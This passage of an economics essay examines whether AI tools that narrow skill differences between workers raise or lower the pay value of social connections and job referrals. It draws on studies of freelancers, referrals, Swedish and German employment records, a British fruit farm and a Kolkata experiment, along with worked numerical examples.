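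Credentials lost weight as well as self-presentation, which matters for the argument about connections. AI makes it easy to write a polished self-description or cover letter, so clients might discount these and look for other evidence of ability. In that case, they should have relied more on job histories and past ratings. Both lost value instead, which suggests that clients cared less about ability itself, though this information also reveals occupation.

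Siddiq and Zhang counted contracts and did not measure what freelancers earned. They expect that price competition may eventually push rates down, but they could not track posted rates over time. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou (2024) found that both employment and earnings fell for freelancers in exposed occupations after AI tools appeared, and that top workers were hit harder. That is closer to direct evidence of a lower return to skill, at least among freelancers.

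### Why interchangeable workers may earn less

Siddiq and Zhang were testing an idea from *The Commoditization of Labor* (Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2026), which was developed to explain low pay in fast food, warehouses and shops rather than the effects of AI. Warehouse workers, for example, used to remember where goods were kept, and now follow directions from a handheld device. In one account of retail warehouses, training time fell from two or three weeks to two or three days. Fukui and colleagues distinguish commoditization from automation because the firm still needs a person for every task.

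In their model, a worker's output is

A = z^s × ω^(1−s)

where z is the quality of the firm's technology, ω is how well the worker suits the job, and s is the share of tasks that the firm has standardised so that anyone can do them. Suppose z is 4, and two workers have an ω of 1 and 4. With no standardisation, they produce 1 and 4. When the firm standardises half the tasks, they produce 2 and 4, and when it standardises everything, both produce 4. The weaker worker catches up and the stronger one gains nothing, much as in the early AI experiments.

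Pay depends on how easily a firm can replace a worker. Fukui and colleagues assume that a job remains when the worker leaves, as a restaurant counter still needs someone to staff it. A firm that has standardised its work can accept almost any applicant, so it fills vacancies quickly and has less reason to attract people with good pay. In the model, a firm with good technology that standardises far enough produces more per worker but pays less, and workers find jobs more easily, though the jobs are worse.

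To see how much this could matter, Fukui and colleagues fitted the model to American firms in 1980 and then let firms invest in standardisation. Firms with more than 10,000 employees raised s from 0.5 to about 0.63. Their output per worker rose by more than 25%, but their wages fell by about 8%. In the model, these firms' pay advantage over the smallest firms shrank from over 50% to about 30%. In the data, it shrank from almost 60% in the 1980s to about 20% in the 2010s.

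In the theory, workers' share of output stays the same if all firms are alike and all standardise, because a worker whom McDonald's threatens to replace can easily get a job at Burger King. The share falls when the most productive firms standardise more than others. Kim (2026), in *Discussion of "The Commoditization of Labor"*, points out that the main effect disappears if jobs do not outlast workers. Kim also asks for direct evidence that large firms have standardised more, since better monitoring of workers or better working conditions might also explain the fall in large firms' pay advantage.

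Kim's first point limits how far the theory applies to Upwork. A client who needs one document translated has no lasting job to refill, so the mechanism that pushes down wages in the model is largely missing. The idea that buyers become less picky when output depends less on who does the work still applies. The theory better fits a company that employs hundreds of support agents and gives them all the same AI assistant.

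### A forecast of lower returns to skill

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, tried to forecast how AI will affect pay across the American workforce. They distinguish between AI making everyone faster at a task (augmentation), doing the task without a person (automation), and reducing the skill the task requires (simplification). Simplification is the levelling effect in the experiments, and Althoff and Reichardt cite a 2026 randomised experiment by Guillermo Cruces and colleagues as further evidence for it.

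They estimated how skills affect pay with data from the older of the two surveys that Deming used. They divided skill into manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal, and asked language models to rate how much of each skill 19,530 tasks require, with and without AI. In their moderate scenario for AI progress, AI most often lowers a skill requirement by one step on a seven-step scale. In their model, someone who is d steps short of what a task requires in one skill works at exp(−0.044 × d²) times the speed of someone who is fully qualified. A worker two steps short is 16% less productive. If AI lowers the requirement by one step, the loss falls to 4%, while a fully qualified worker gains nothing.

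In the moderate scenario, average wages are 28% higher and the ratio of a high earner's wage (at the 90th percentile) to a low earner's (at the 10th) falls by 24%. The ratio falls by 13% if AI progresses slowly and by 33% if it progresses rapidly. Simplification causes the fall, since augmentation and automation alone would raise inequality slightly. Skilled workers still earn more in this forecast, but the returns to all five skills fall, most for verbal skill and least for manual and mathematical skill. Each extra step of verbal skill reduces a new worker's gain from AI by only about 0.8 percentage points, while the average new worker's gain is equivalent to a 37% rise in pay.

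In the wage equation, r_s falls and a rises. This result depends on Althoff and Reichardt's assumption that employers compete so hard for workers that pay always equals what a worker adds to output. Fukui and colleagues assume the opposite. Under Althoff and Reichardt's assumption, weak workers get the gain when AI makes them more productive. If employers have power over pay, they could keep much of that gain. Neither model includes connections, so neither can show whether r_c rises or falls.

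The forecast also leaves out unemployment, income from owning companies, and new kinds of work that AI may create. It assumes at first that everyone uses AI, although less skilled workers have been slower to adopt it. When Althoff and Reichardt included the cost of learning to use AI, the fall in the wage ratio shrank to 15% and the average wage gain dropped from 28% to 0.3%. Some results have also changed between versions; in the November 2025 draft, mathematics was the only skill whose return increased.

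Job advertisements give some support to the idea that AI is simplifying work. Althoff and Reichardt scored advertisements for expertise using Autor and Thompson's method of counting rare, specialised words. Before 2022, the scores showed no unusual trend in occupations that they expected AI to simplify. By early 2026, the scores in those occupations had fallen relative to others by about 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of predicted simplification. But employers now use AI to write advertisements too, and Emma Wiles and John Horton have found that AI-written drafts are more generic. Some of the decline may therefore come from changes in how employers write advertisements rather than in what the jobs require.

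By the end of 2024, employees' wages had changed much less than these theories might suggest. Wong cites two studies, by Menaka Hampole and colleagues and by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which found almost no effect on the earnings of senior workers in occupations exposed to AI, even as firms hired fewer beginners. Employers rarely cut current employees' pay, so a lower return to skill may first affect who gets hired and what newcomers earn.

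Wong also expects a different outcome in the long run. Wong's theory is that AI learns from records such as text, so it cannot acquire what people learn only by living through a situation, such as noticing that a student has stopped following the lesson. As AI makes everything else cheaper, Wong expects customers to spend a larger share of their money on work that needs such experience, raising its pay. Wong's example is IKEA, which launched a chatbot in 2021 that was resolving about 47% of customer inquiries within two years. IKEA retrained 8,500 call-centre workers to advise customers remotely on interior design. Drawing out what a customer wants from a room is a social skill, so even if Wong is right, the higher pay would reward social skill rather than social connections.

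## How connections raise pay

Whether automation would raise the return to connections, and not just lower the return to skill, depends on how connections raise pay. They can do so in four ways. An accountant's former flatmate who runs a finance department, for example, might mention a vacancy before the firm advertises it, or vouch for the accountant to a colleague who is hiring. If the firm pays more than others for the same work, the flatmate could raise the accountant's pay by helping them get hired there. Or the accountant might stay in their current job and use an offer from the flatmate to get a raise.

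### Hearing of a vacancy

The common estimate that half of jobs come through contacts is about right for the United States, though the figure depends on what surveys ask. Most surveys of job-seekers find that 50% to 60% used a referral, according to Lester, Rivers and Topa (2023) in *The Heterogeneous Impact of Referrals on Labor Market Outcomes*. In their own data, from 2013 to 2018, about 40% of American employees had used one to get their current job. *Do Informal Referrals Lead to Better Matches?* (Brown, Setren and Topa, 2012) cites a range of 25% to 40% for the share of people in most European countries who heard about their job through informal contacts. In Kolkata, Beaman and Magruder (2012) found in *Who Gets the Job Referral?* that 45% of the employees they studied had helped a friend or relative get a job with the same employer.

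Hearing of more vacancies raises pay because a worker with several offers can take the best one. Suppose each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between $20 and $30 an hour. On average, the best offer pays $25.00 for a worker with one offer, $26.67 for a worker with two, and $27.50 for a worker with three. Each extra offer adds less than the one before, so a tip about a vacancy is worth most to someone who has few other prospects.

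Granovetter's job-changers mostly heard of work from acquaintances, but they also had many more acquaintances than close friends. Brown and colleagues cite a study of Facebook data by Laura Gee and Jason Jones, which found that people got more jobs through acquaintances because they had so many of them, but that any one close friend was more likely to lead to a job than any one acquaintance.

The professional networking site LinkedIn randomly varied the connections it suggested to more than 20 million members, so some people ended up with more weak ties than others for reasons unrelated to their ambition or talent. Karthik Rajkumar and co-authors reported in 2022 that weaker ties led to more job moves up to a point, and that ties of moderate strength, measured by the number of shared contacts, helped most. Weak ties helped more in highly digital industries, and strong ties helped more in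 less digital ones. This fits poorly with Saloi's prediction of a return to family hiring, which uses the software industry as an example. The experiment did not measure earnings.

### Vouching for a worker

Montgomery (1991), in *Social Networks and Labor-Market Outcomes*, showed why a firm might pay more to someone a good employee knows. Okafor (2020), in *Seeing Through Color Blindness*, restates the model and extends it to two social groups. In the model, half of all workers are good, meaning they produce something of value, and the rest produce nothing. Firms can't tell them apart before hiring and must set the wage in advance. Each firm employs at most one worker at a time, and new firms can enter freely, so a firm that hires strangers only breaks even. The model has two periods, and each worker works in only one.

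1. In the first period, every firm hires a stranger and then learns whether that worker is good.
2. Each of these workers knows one second-period worker with probability τ. The acquaintance has the same ability as the worker with probability α, which is more than a half.
3. A firm can send a wage offer to its worker's acquaintance.
4. Second-period workers accept their highest offer. Those without offers look for a job on the open market.

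Only firms with a good worker make offers in step 3, because a bad worker's acquaintance is probably bad too.

An invented example shows what happens to pay. Let τ be 0.5 and α be 0.8, and suppose a good worker produces $60 an hour. A good second-period worker receives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 offers on average, and a bad one receives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. When there are many workers, the chance of receiving no offer at all is e^−0.4, or 67%, for a good worker and e^−0.1, or 90%, for a bad one. The share of good workers among those left on the open market is therefore

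0.67 ÷ (0.67 + 0.90) ≈ 0.43

and firms there pay about $25.50 an hour, which is what the average worker on that market produces.

A firm with a good employee expects the employee's acquaintance to produce 80% of $60, or $48. It would like to pay $25.50, but the acquaintance may also know someone at another firm and will take the higher offer. A firm that offers barely more than $25.50 makes about $19.30 an hour on each worker it gets, but gets the worker only 72% of the time. A firm that offers $34.10 always gets the worker and makes $13.90. Every offer between these two yields the same expected profit as they do, so offers spread across the range, and the average referred worker earns about $30.20.

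Two equally good workers can thus earn different amounts because only one knows a good employee. The worker without the tie also earns less because of other people's connections. If firms could not use referrals, everyone would earn $30, the average output of all workers. Referrals take more good workers than bad ones off the open market, so pay there falls to $25.50. Economists call this a lemons effect, after the used-car market, where sellers of good cars may stay away.

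The gap depends on how likely good workers are to know other good workers. If α rises to 0.9, pay on the open market falls to about $24.10 and average referred pay rises to $30.60. If α is 0.5, employers learn nothing from a recommendation and everyone earns $30. The same would happen if a machine made all workers equally good. In *Information channels in labor markets*, Casella and Hanaki let workers in Montgomery's model pay for a signal of their ability, and found that firms still relied heavily on referrals.

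Hensvik and Nordström Skans (2012), in *Social Networks, Employee Selection and Labor Market Outcomes*, tested the model with twenty years of Swedish records. About 10% of new recruits had previously worked alongside someone already at the firm, which they treated as a link that might have led to a referral. They measured ability with military draft tests, assuming that employers cannot fully observe what the tests measure. Employees with high scores were more likely to have a link to a new recruit. Recruits with links had higher scores than others and started on higher pay. Linked recruits also earned more if the former colleague had high scores, which is the model's most distinctive prediction. The patterns were much weaker for recruits who had worked at the same workplace as a current employee but at a different time, so the firms were probably not just recruiting from workplaces with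 good staff.

### Separating the connection from the worker

The effect of connections on pay is hard to measure because workers who use contacts differ from those who don't. Able people may know more people who can hire them, and because they would earn more anyway, a simple comparison of pay would overstate the effect. People who struggle to find work may also turn to relatives, which would bias the comparison in the other direction because they would earn less anyway.

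Lester and colleagues used a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that asks employees how they learned about their job. They separated referrals by friends and relatives from those by business contacts, such as former co-workers and supervisors. The table compares each group's starting pay with that of workers who had no referral.

| Workers compared have the same | Business contact | Friend or relative | Any referral |
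|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, race, family situation and region | +17.5% | −8.9% | +0.5% |
| And skill level of occupation | +16.0% | −4.5% | +2.8% |
| And previous wage | +8.9% | −2.4% | +1.7% |

Simply comparing workers with and without a referral would suggest that connections do not affect pay, since every figure in the last column could be due to chance. Controlling for a worker's previous wage, a rough measure of everything about the worker that the survey leaves out, cuts the premium for business contacts by about half and leaves no clear penalty for friends and relatives. But the previous wage may partly reflect earlier connections, so this adjustment could remove part of the return it is meant to isolate.

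Dustmann, Glitz and colleagues (2015), in *Referral-based Job Search Networks*, used records that followed workers in the Munich area from job to job between 1980 and 2001. They could compare a person's pay in different jobs and compare people within the same firm. The records did not show who had a referral, so as a stand-in they calculated, for each minority worker, the share of the firm's staff who had the same nationality in the year before the worker joined. A Turkish worker who joins a firm with many Turkish employees is more likely to have got in through one of them. Survey answers linked to the records supported this. When the share was 10 percentage points higher, minority workers were 9.8 points more likely to have used a contact.

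Dustmann and colleagues found that, after allowing for permanent differences between workers and between firms, starting pay was 0.66% higher when the share of a firm's workers from the new hire's own ethnic group was 10 percentage points higher. If that higher share raised the chance of a referral by 9.8 points, a referral raised starting pay by 6.7%. Their theoretical model implies an increase of 26.9 points instead, which gives 2.5%. They treat the two pay figures as upper and lower bounds, and a smaller survey that recorded referrals directly gave 3.3%. The premium faded and disappeared after a little more than three years. Referred workers were also less likely to leave at first, and this difference faded too.

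Dustmann and colleagues explain why the pay premium for referred workers fades by the early information a referral gives both worker and employer. Someone without a referral may accept a job that looks like a poor fit, because it might turn out well and they can leave if it doesn't. A referred worker has a clearer idea of the job and turns down poor fits. After a few years, workers and employers know how good each match is, and many of the badly matched workers hired without referrals have left. Based on the lowest estimate of the pay premium, uncertainty about the match is 41.4% lower for referred workers. In this theory, the employer learns sooner what it would have learned anyway, so the effect on pay is temporary.

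### Inside firms that use referrals

Brown and colleagues studied the personnel records of a US financial company with 2,000 to 5,000 staff, which received 62,127 applications for 315 positions. Referred candidates made up 6% of applicants, 21% of interviewees and 29% of hires, while candidates from internet job boards made up 60% of applicants and 24% of hires. A referred applicant was about twelve times as likely to be hired as one from a job board. The advantage in pay was much smaller. Referred workers started on 2.1% more than others, but the gap closed by the third year, and from the fifth year they earned less.

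Referred workers at this company were about 15% less likely than others to leave in any period, and no more likely to be promoted. Their later pay disadvantage disappeared when Brown and colleagues compared only people who stayed at least five years, which suggests that it arose because poorly paid workers were more likely to leave if they had not been referred. Brown and colleagues claim no causal effect, because their data include little information about the applicants. But if even a small part of the difference in hiring is due to the referral, connections at this company affected who got hired far more than what they were paid.

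*The Facts About Referrals* (Burks, Cowgill and colleagues, 2013) used data from nine large call-centre, trucking and technology firms to measure workers' output directly. Referred workers did no better on everyday measures, such as the share of calls that led to a sale, but they had fewer trucking accidents, produced more patents and quit less often. They were also substantially more profitable, but they earned more than other workers only in the technology firms, and only modestly, so employers kept most of the gain.

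Unlike Hensvik and Nordström Skans, Burks and colleagues found that referred workers scored no higher on tests of cognitive ability. The Swedish study found its clearest effects in skilled jobs, but the American sample also included highly skilled engineers, so job skill does not explain the difference. Burks and colleagues conclude that none of three leading theories explains all their results: Montgomery's idea that good workers know good workers, the idea that referrals reduce uncertainty, and the idea that the person who made the referral monitors, coaches or encourages the new worker.

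Amanda Pallais and Emily Sands studied referrals in a field experiment in an online labour market, using workers in the Philippines. Referred workers performed better than other applicants. They benefited from working with the person who had referred them, but Pallais and Sands found no sign that this person influenced them when the two worked separately. As Dustmann and colleagues point out, the experiment compared referred workers with everyone who applied, whereas an employer would choose between a referred candidate and the best unreferred one. Part of the advantage might therefore disappear in a firm that screens its applicants well.

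### Getting into a firm that pays more

Comparing workers within the same firm keeps pay differences between firms from distorting the results, but it also leaves out the rent a worker gains by getting into a high-paying firm.

*Employee Referrals and Efficiency Wages* (2002) offers a theory of why connections might lead to jobs at high-paying firms. An efficiency wage is one that a firm sets above the going rate so that workers have something to lose if they are caught slacking. In the model, employees who refer someone also press that person to work hard. This makes referrals especially useful to firms that would otherwise have to pay a lot to keep their staff working, so well-connected people end up in the high-paying jobs. The same pressure lets these firms pay less than they otherwise would, so some of the connection's value goes to the employer.

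Connections can also lead workers to firms that pay less. In data from Dustmann and colleagues, minority workers who joined firms with many people of their own nationality earned less. The association weakened when the researchers compared each worker's pay across jobs, and turned positive only when they allowed for differences between firms. A Turkish worker in Munich might therefore have earned more than similar colleagues because of a referral, but less than at a firm where the worker knew nobody. However, the share of compatriots is only a proxy for referrals, and people may cluster in low-paying firms for other reasons, such as where they live.

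### Bargaining with an offer from elsewhere

A contact at another firm can raise a worker's pay without any change of job. In the model that Lester and colleagues use, a worker receives the value of the best alternative plus a share of whatever the current job produces beyond that. For workers with degrees, they set the share at 27.2%, an estimate from earlier research. Suppose an accountant produces $50 an hour and would be no worse off unemployed than working for $20. Leaving aside the chance of later offers, which the full model includes, the wage is

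20 + 0.272 × (50 − 20) = $28.16

If the former flatmate's firm, where the accountant would produce $40, is willing to pay up to that amount, the wage at the current firm rises to

40 + 0.272 × (50 − 40) = $42.72

The accountant is no more productive than before, and the employer has learned nothing new about the accountant's ability. The flatmate also does not need to vouch for anyone inside the current firm.

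*Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* (2025) makes the same general point, that more options mean better expected pay and promotions. A study of Danish records by Sydnee Caldwell and Nikolaj Harmon, which Lester and colleagues describe, comes closest to showing this in practice. Workers changed jobs more often and their pay grew faster when former co-workers at other firms were a better source of information about vacancies. Connections could still raise pay this way even if AI made applicants hard to tell apart, as long as firms competed for them, but the effect would weaken if employers could easily replace any worker.

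### Friends and relatives compared with business contacts

The survey used by Lester and colleagues suggests that bargaining explains part of the difference between types of referral. Compared with workers who had no referral, those who got their job through a business contact were 5 percentage points more likely to have been in touch with another employer in the previous four weeks, while those who came through friends or relatives were about 4 points less likely. The business-contact group had been in their jobs for about 17% less time than workers without a referral, and the friends-and-family group for about 24% more. Neither group was more satisfied with their jobs than other workers, so the friends-and-family group were probably staying because they lacked other offers.

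To estimate what each type of referral contributes, Lester and colleagues built a model in which otherwise similar workers differ in a hidden ability. They adjusted the model until it matched the survey and then simulated ten years of working life with one type of referral removed. In the market for workers with degrees, business contacts mostly brought offers to people who already had many offers. The abler workers heard from employers through business contacts about thirty times as often as the less able, but only about twice as often through friends and relatives.

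Friends and relatives brought fewer offers but better matches. For an able worker with a degree, a job found through them produced about 21% more than one found through a business contact. Less able workers without degrees depended most on friends and relatives, and would have earned 11.2% less without their help. Without business contacts, these workers would have earned only 2% less, while workers with degrees would have earned about 5% less. The raw comparisons gave almost the opposite impression because people with poor prospects relied on their families.

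These figures depend on the model. Lester and colleagues assume that workers who lose one source of offers don't find more jobs through others, which probably overstates each source's importance. Estimates also vary: the Philadelphia Fed's *How Do Job Referrals Impact the US Labor Market* attributes more than 15% of low-skilled workers' earnings to friends and relatives, while the 2023 paper estimates the loss for that group as a whole at 2.6%.

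Lester and colleagues argue that their results don't fit favouritism, because jobs found through relatives were productive. In their data, relatives mostly helped people with few alternatives find jobs that needed less education. The family firms Saloi imagines would instead hire relatives for work that now pays well.

### Would losing middle-skill jobs increase referral hiring?

Automation could make referrals more common, even if no firm changed how it hires, by removing jobs that firms usually fill in other ways. Lester, Rivers and Topa (2018), in *Job Referrals and Skills*, found that employers used referrals most for low-skill and high-skill jobs and less for middle-skill jobs. Polarization shifted employment away from middle-skill jobs and toward the other two groups. Brown and colleagues found a similar pattern within the company they studied, where a referral improved the chance of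 a job offer most for support staff and executives.

In the 2023 paper, Lester and colleagues ranked occupations from 0 to 100 by pay and education. For each extra point, the share of workers who had used a business contact was 0.08 percentage points higher, and the share who had used a friend or relative was 0.18 points lower. Office work scores 47, business and financial work 81, and food preparation 17. The table uses these figures to estimate roughly how much the chance of each type of referral would change for workers moving out of office jobs.

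| Move from office work to | Business contact | Friend or relative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and finance | +2.7 points | −6.1 points | −3.4 points |
| Food preparation | −2.4 points | +5.4 points | +3.0 points |
| Half to each | +0.2 points | −0.4 points | −0.2 points |

If 10% of all American workers left office jobs and split equally between the other two job categories, the overall share who had used a referral would fall by only about 0.02 points, because the effects of the two moves would almost cancel out.

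That result partly reflects the method, since a straight line can't capture higher use at both ends of the scale. Under a more generous assumption, employers fill low-skill and high-skill jobs through referrals 10 percentage points more often than middle-skill ones. The 10-point gap is a guess, because the 2018 summary gives no figure. If 12% of all jobs moved from the middle to the ends, which is about as large as the growth in highly social jobs that Deming found over three decades, the share of jobs filled through referrals would rise by 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 points, from perhaps 50% to 51%. For referral hiring to increase much, employers would have to use it more within each kind of job.

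## Why levelling skills can lower or raise the value of a connection

If AI changed how much workers differ in ability, employers might use referrals more or less within each kind of job. In Montgomery's model, a machine that made all workers equally good would end the extra pay for referred workers. Saloi expects the opposite, that equal ability would lead employers to hire their relatives. Both could be right about different kinds of connection. When candidates are alike, an employer has less use for a connection that provides information about them, but also gives up less by hiring someone as a favour.

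### Two applicants for one job

The following example is original, and its numbers are invented. The owner of a small firm has one job and two applicants, and would pay either one the same wage. The value of what each applicant would produce in a year follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with the same average for both and a standard deviation, σ, of $20,000. About two-thirds of such applicants would produce within $20,000 of the average.

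Suppose the owner knows nothing about either applicant, but has a friend who knows both and will honestly say which is better. On average, the better of two applicants produces σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, more than the average applicant. With σ at $20,000, the friend's advice is worth $11,300 a year. If AI halves σ to $10,000, the advice is worth $5,600. With ten applicants instead of two, the multiplier rises from 0.56 to 1.54, but halving σ still halves the value of the advice.

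Now suppose the owner can see exactly how good both applicants are, and one of them is a cousin. Hiring the cousin is worth an extra $10,000 a year to the owner, perhaps because the family would otherwise have to support the cousin. The owner therefore hires the cousin unless the stranger would produce at least $10,000 more. The chance that the cousin gets the job is

Φ(10,000 ÷ (√2 × σ))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The chance is 64% when σ is $20,000 and 76% when σ is $10,000. Without the family tie it would be 50%. The owner picks the cousin over a better stranger in 26% of hires, up from 14%. The output that the firm loses to favouritism, averaged over all hires, rises from about $700 to $1,200 a year. Each bad choice costs slightly less than before, but the owner makes many more of them.

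In practice, most employers know something about strangers from their applications. Let ρ be the reliability of applications, meaning the share of the differences between them that reflects real differences in ability. An owner who hires the person with the better application gains 0.56σ√ρ on average, so a completely trustworthy referral adds only the remainder:

value of a referral = 0.56σ(1 − √ρ)

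The table shows this value for three levels of reliability, along with the cousin's chance of getting the job.

| Spread in output (σ) | Referral adds, if ρ = 0.5 | Referral adds, if ρ = 0.2 | Referral adds, if ρ = 0 | Cousin's chance of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $3,300 | $6,200 | $11,300 | 64% |
| $10,000 | $1,700 | $3,100 | $5,600 | 76% |
| $5,000 | $800 | $1,600 | $2,800 | 92% |

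Suppose the spread in output, σ, starts at $20,000 and the reliability of applications, ρ, starts at 0.5. A referral then adds $3,300. If AI halves the spread but leaves applications as reliable as before, the referral adds only $1,700. If AI also makes applications uninformative, the referral adds $5,600. If the spread falls to $5,000, the referral adds less than $3,300 even when applications are uninformative.

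The referral becomes more valuable if σ(1 − √ρ) rises above its starting value of about $5,900. If applications reveal nothing (ρ = 0), the referral gains value unless σ falls by more than 71%. If σ halves, the referral gains value only if ρ drops below 0.17.

Levelling skills would lower ρ even if nobody used AI to write an application. Applications differ partly because of ability and partly because of luck and polish. If differences in ability halve while luck and polish matter as much as before, ρ falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the referral adds $3,100, almost the same as at the start. So levelling alone might barely change what an employer gains from an honest referral. For the gain to rise much, applications would have to get worse for other reasons, such as everyone using the same software to write them.

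These results depend on the assumptions that the applicants' abilities are unrelated to each other, the cousin is as able on average as the stranger, the referral is always right, and the wage is fixed. The fixed wage matters most for Saloi's prediction, because a stranger who could offer to work for $10,000 less would cancel out the cousin's advantage. The dollar values are what the employer gains from a referral, and the worker may get only part of that, whereas the cousin gets the job.

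A hired manager, unlike an owner, does not bear the full loss from a weak recruit. If the manager bears a share w of the lost output, the cousin's chance of getting the job becomes Φ(10,000 ÷ (w × √2 × σ)). Halving w has the same effect on that chance as halving σ, so experiments that change a manager's stake in performance give indirect evidence about what would happen if AI levelled skills.

### Fruit pickers and their managers

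*Social Connections and Incentives in the Workplace* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2006) describes such an experiment on a British fruit farm in the summer of 2003. It covered 393 pickers and 10 managers, all university students from Eastern Europe who lived on the farm. Pickers earned a fixed amount per kilogram. Managers did not pick fruit. Each moved about 20 pickers to new rows and replaced their full crates. A manager could raise a friend's pay by giving them a row with more fruit or replacing their crates first. A picker who waits five minutes in every hour for a crate loses about 8% of their output.

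Bandiera and colleagues counted a picker and a manager as connected if they had the same nationality, lived within five caravans of each other or had arrived on the farm at about the same time, rather than asking who was friends with whom. A senior employee assigned people to fields each day, mainly according to how much fruit was ready, so the same picker worked under a connected manager on some days but not on others.

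At first, managers earned a fixed wage. A picker was 9.5% more productive, and so earned 9.5% more, when connected to all the managers in the field than when connected to none. On 27 June the researchers added a bonus for managers that depended on the average output of the pickers in the field. From then on, connections made no measurable difference, although the bonus raised managers' hourly earnings by only about 7% on average. The effect stopped abruptly, whereas it might have faded gradually if pickers had simply made new friends over the summer.

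Managers had limited time, so they could help their friends only by neglecting someone else. When managers earned a fixed wage, a connection to a manager raised a picker's output by 13% if a quarter of the pickers in the field had one, by 4% if three-quarters did, and not at all if everyone did.

In the published version, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2009) also compared pickers by ability. Managers on fixed wages favoured their friends regardless of ability, while managers with a bonus gave their attention to the best pickers, friends or not. According to Innovation Growth Lab's summary, once the bonus began, less able pickers became less productive under managers they were connected to. The most able pickers gained, especially when they had no connection to their managers.

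The theoretical model in the 2006 paper predicts that levelling skills would instead raise the value of a connection. In the model, a manager chooses between helping an abler stranger and a weaker friend. Suppose friendship does not make the manager's help more effective. If effort is four times as burdensome for the friend as for the stranger, the manager is certain to help the friend only if an extra pound of the friend's pay matters to the manager more than 3.5 times as much as the bonus from an extra pound of average output. If effort is only three times as burdensome, the threshold falls to 2.5 times. The experiment changed the bonus but not the pickers' abilities, so it tested only part of this prediction.

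The farm was also unusual, so favouritism could be more or less common in other workplaces. It weighed each picker's fruit, so managers could not favour friends with generous appraisals, and other pickers could see who got the best rows. Bandiera and colleagues expect more favouritism where managers can hide it. They also note that friendship may help more in complicated jobs, where people need to solve problems together, than it did in fruit picking.

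### Choosing whom to refer in Kolkata

People who recommend a friend for a job also weigh the friend's interests against the employer's. Beaman and Magruder tested how they do this by creating a short-term job in Kolkata. They recruited 561 men door to door and paid each 135 rupees, more than most of them earned in a day, to answer a survey and solve puzzles with coloured squares. They then offered each man a fee to bring back a male friend or relative who would be good at the puzzles. Some were offered a fixed fee of between 60 and 110 rupees, and others 60 rupees plus a bonus of up to 20 or 50 rupees that depended on how well the friend or relative did.

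About 15% of the men on fixed fees brought a relative and about 13% brought a co-worker. With the 50-rupee bonus, the men were about 7 percentage points less likely to bring a relative and 8 points more likely to bring a co-worker. The 20-rupee bonus made no clear difference. To make sure that the bonus affected only the choice of person, Beaman and Magruder told each man and the newcomer he brought that they would pay the full bonus regardless of the newcomer's performance. They said this before the newcomer started, so he had no reason to work harder to earn money for his friend.

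Only men who had done well on the puzzles themselves brought better recruits when they could earn the bonus. They could also predict how their recruits would do. Among them, the recruits of men who expected a perfect score did 0.8 standard deviations better than the recruits of men who expected no correct answers. The predictions of men who had done badly did not help predict their recruits' scores. In the two-applicant example, a referral from a man who had done badly would add nothing, however unreliable applications had become.

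Beaman and Magruder's model shows why knowledge and money both matter. Someone will recommend the better worker over a person they would rather help only if

bonus > s ÷ (2β − 1)

Suppose someone gains 20 rupees more, in gratitude or future help, from recommending the weaker of two people. If they have a 90% chance of judging ability correctly, a bonus of 25 rupees is enough to make them recommend the stronger person. If that chance is 60%, it takes more than 100 rupees.

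If AI narrowed the differences between recruits, an employer would gain less from hiring the better one and would have less reason to pay a bonus large enough to attract him. Employees would then have more reason to recommend relatives, which is close to what Saloi predicts. But none of the Kolkata treatments narrowed the differences between workers, so this conclusion is an inference from the model.

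Financial incentives do not always change whom people recommend. *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?* reports a recruitment experiment for a firm in Malawi in which men referred few women, and performance pay did not change that. When the recruiters asked specifically for women, the men could refer qualified ones. If managers favour friends partly out of habit, or because they never think of anyone else, making favouritism less costly may change hiring less than the formula suggests.

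### Time with the boss

Inside a firm, a connection to a manager can also affect promotion. *The Old Boys' Club* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2023) studies a large financial institution that moved managers between teams, so how well employees got on with their manager depended partly on chance. Employees who had more face-to-face contact with their manager were promoted at a higher rate. The paper estimates that this could explain a third of the gender gap in promotions at the firm.

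Managers might promote the people they talk to because they like them or because they know more about their work. If managers mostly promote people they like, AI that levels skills would make conversations with the boss more valuable, because the firm would lose less when a manager passed over a better colleague. If managers mostly use conversations to learn about people's work, levelling skills would make those conversations less valuable, because there would be smaller differences in skill to learn about. A smaller skill gap could therefore widen or narrow the gender gap in promotions, depending on why contact helps.

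### Do gaps in output shrink, or only in percentage terms?

Favouritism becomes cheaper only if AI reduces the absolute difference in value between what two workers produce, not just the percentage gap. In *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, Chen and Meng (2026) assume that AI adds the same amount to everyone's output. Suppose two analysts write 10 and 20 reports a month, and AI adds 30 to each, so they now write 40 and 50. The weaker analyst has gone from half as productive as the stronger one to 80% as productive, but an owner who hires the weaker one as a favour still loses 10 reports a month. The favour is cheaper only if each report now sells for less.

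The figures Chen and Meng cite suggest that the gap does shrink. In the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, AI assistance helped the weakest fifth of agents resolve 35% more issues and left the best fifth almost unchanged. Chen and Meng treat this as evidence for their assumption that AI adds the same amount to everyone's output, but in that case the best agents' output would have risen too. On this evidence, at least for work of this kind, σ falls and favouring a connection sacrifices less output.

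Chen and Meng's model also gives workers a reason to want connections even if σ stays the same. They expect AI to shift value from workers' skills to things that firms own, such as data and computing power. If the firms with the most of these assets share some of their profits with staff, they will pay workers of any ability more than other firms do. In the two-applicant example, the family tie raised the cousin's chance of getting the job by 14 percentage points when σ was $20,000 and by 26 points when σ was $10,000. If the job pays $10 an hour more than the alternatives, the tie is worth $1.40 an hour to the cousin in the first case and $2.60 in the second. If σ is $10,000 and the extra pay rises to $15, the tie is worth $3.90. In the model, this concentration of value reverses if AI becomes a cheap commodity that any firm can use.

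### Degrees instead of friends

Employers who learn little from applications might ask for degrees and other credentials instead of asking friends. Chen and Meng predict that they will. In the model, an employer sees a noisy measure of each candidate's ability, such as the result of a trial task, and also sees whether the candidate has a credential. The employer then estimates:

expected ability = ρ × score + (1 − ρ) × average ability of people with the same credential

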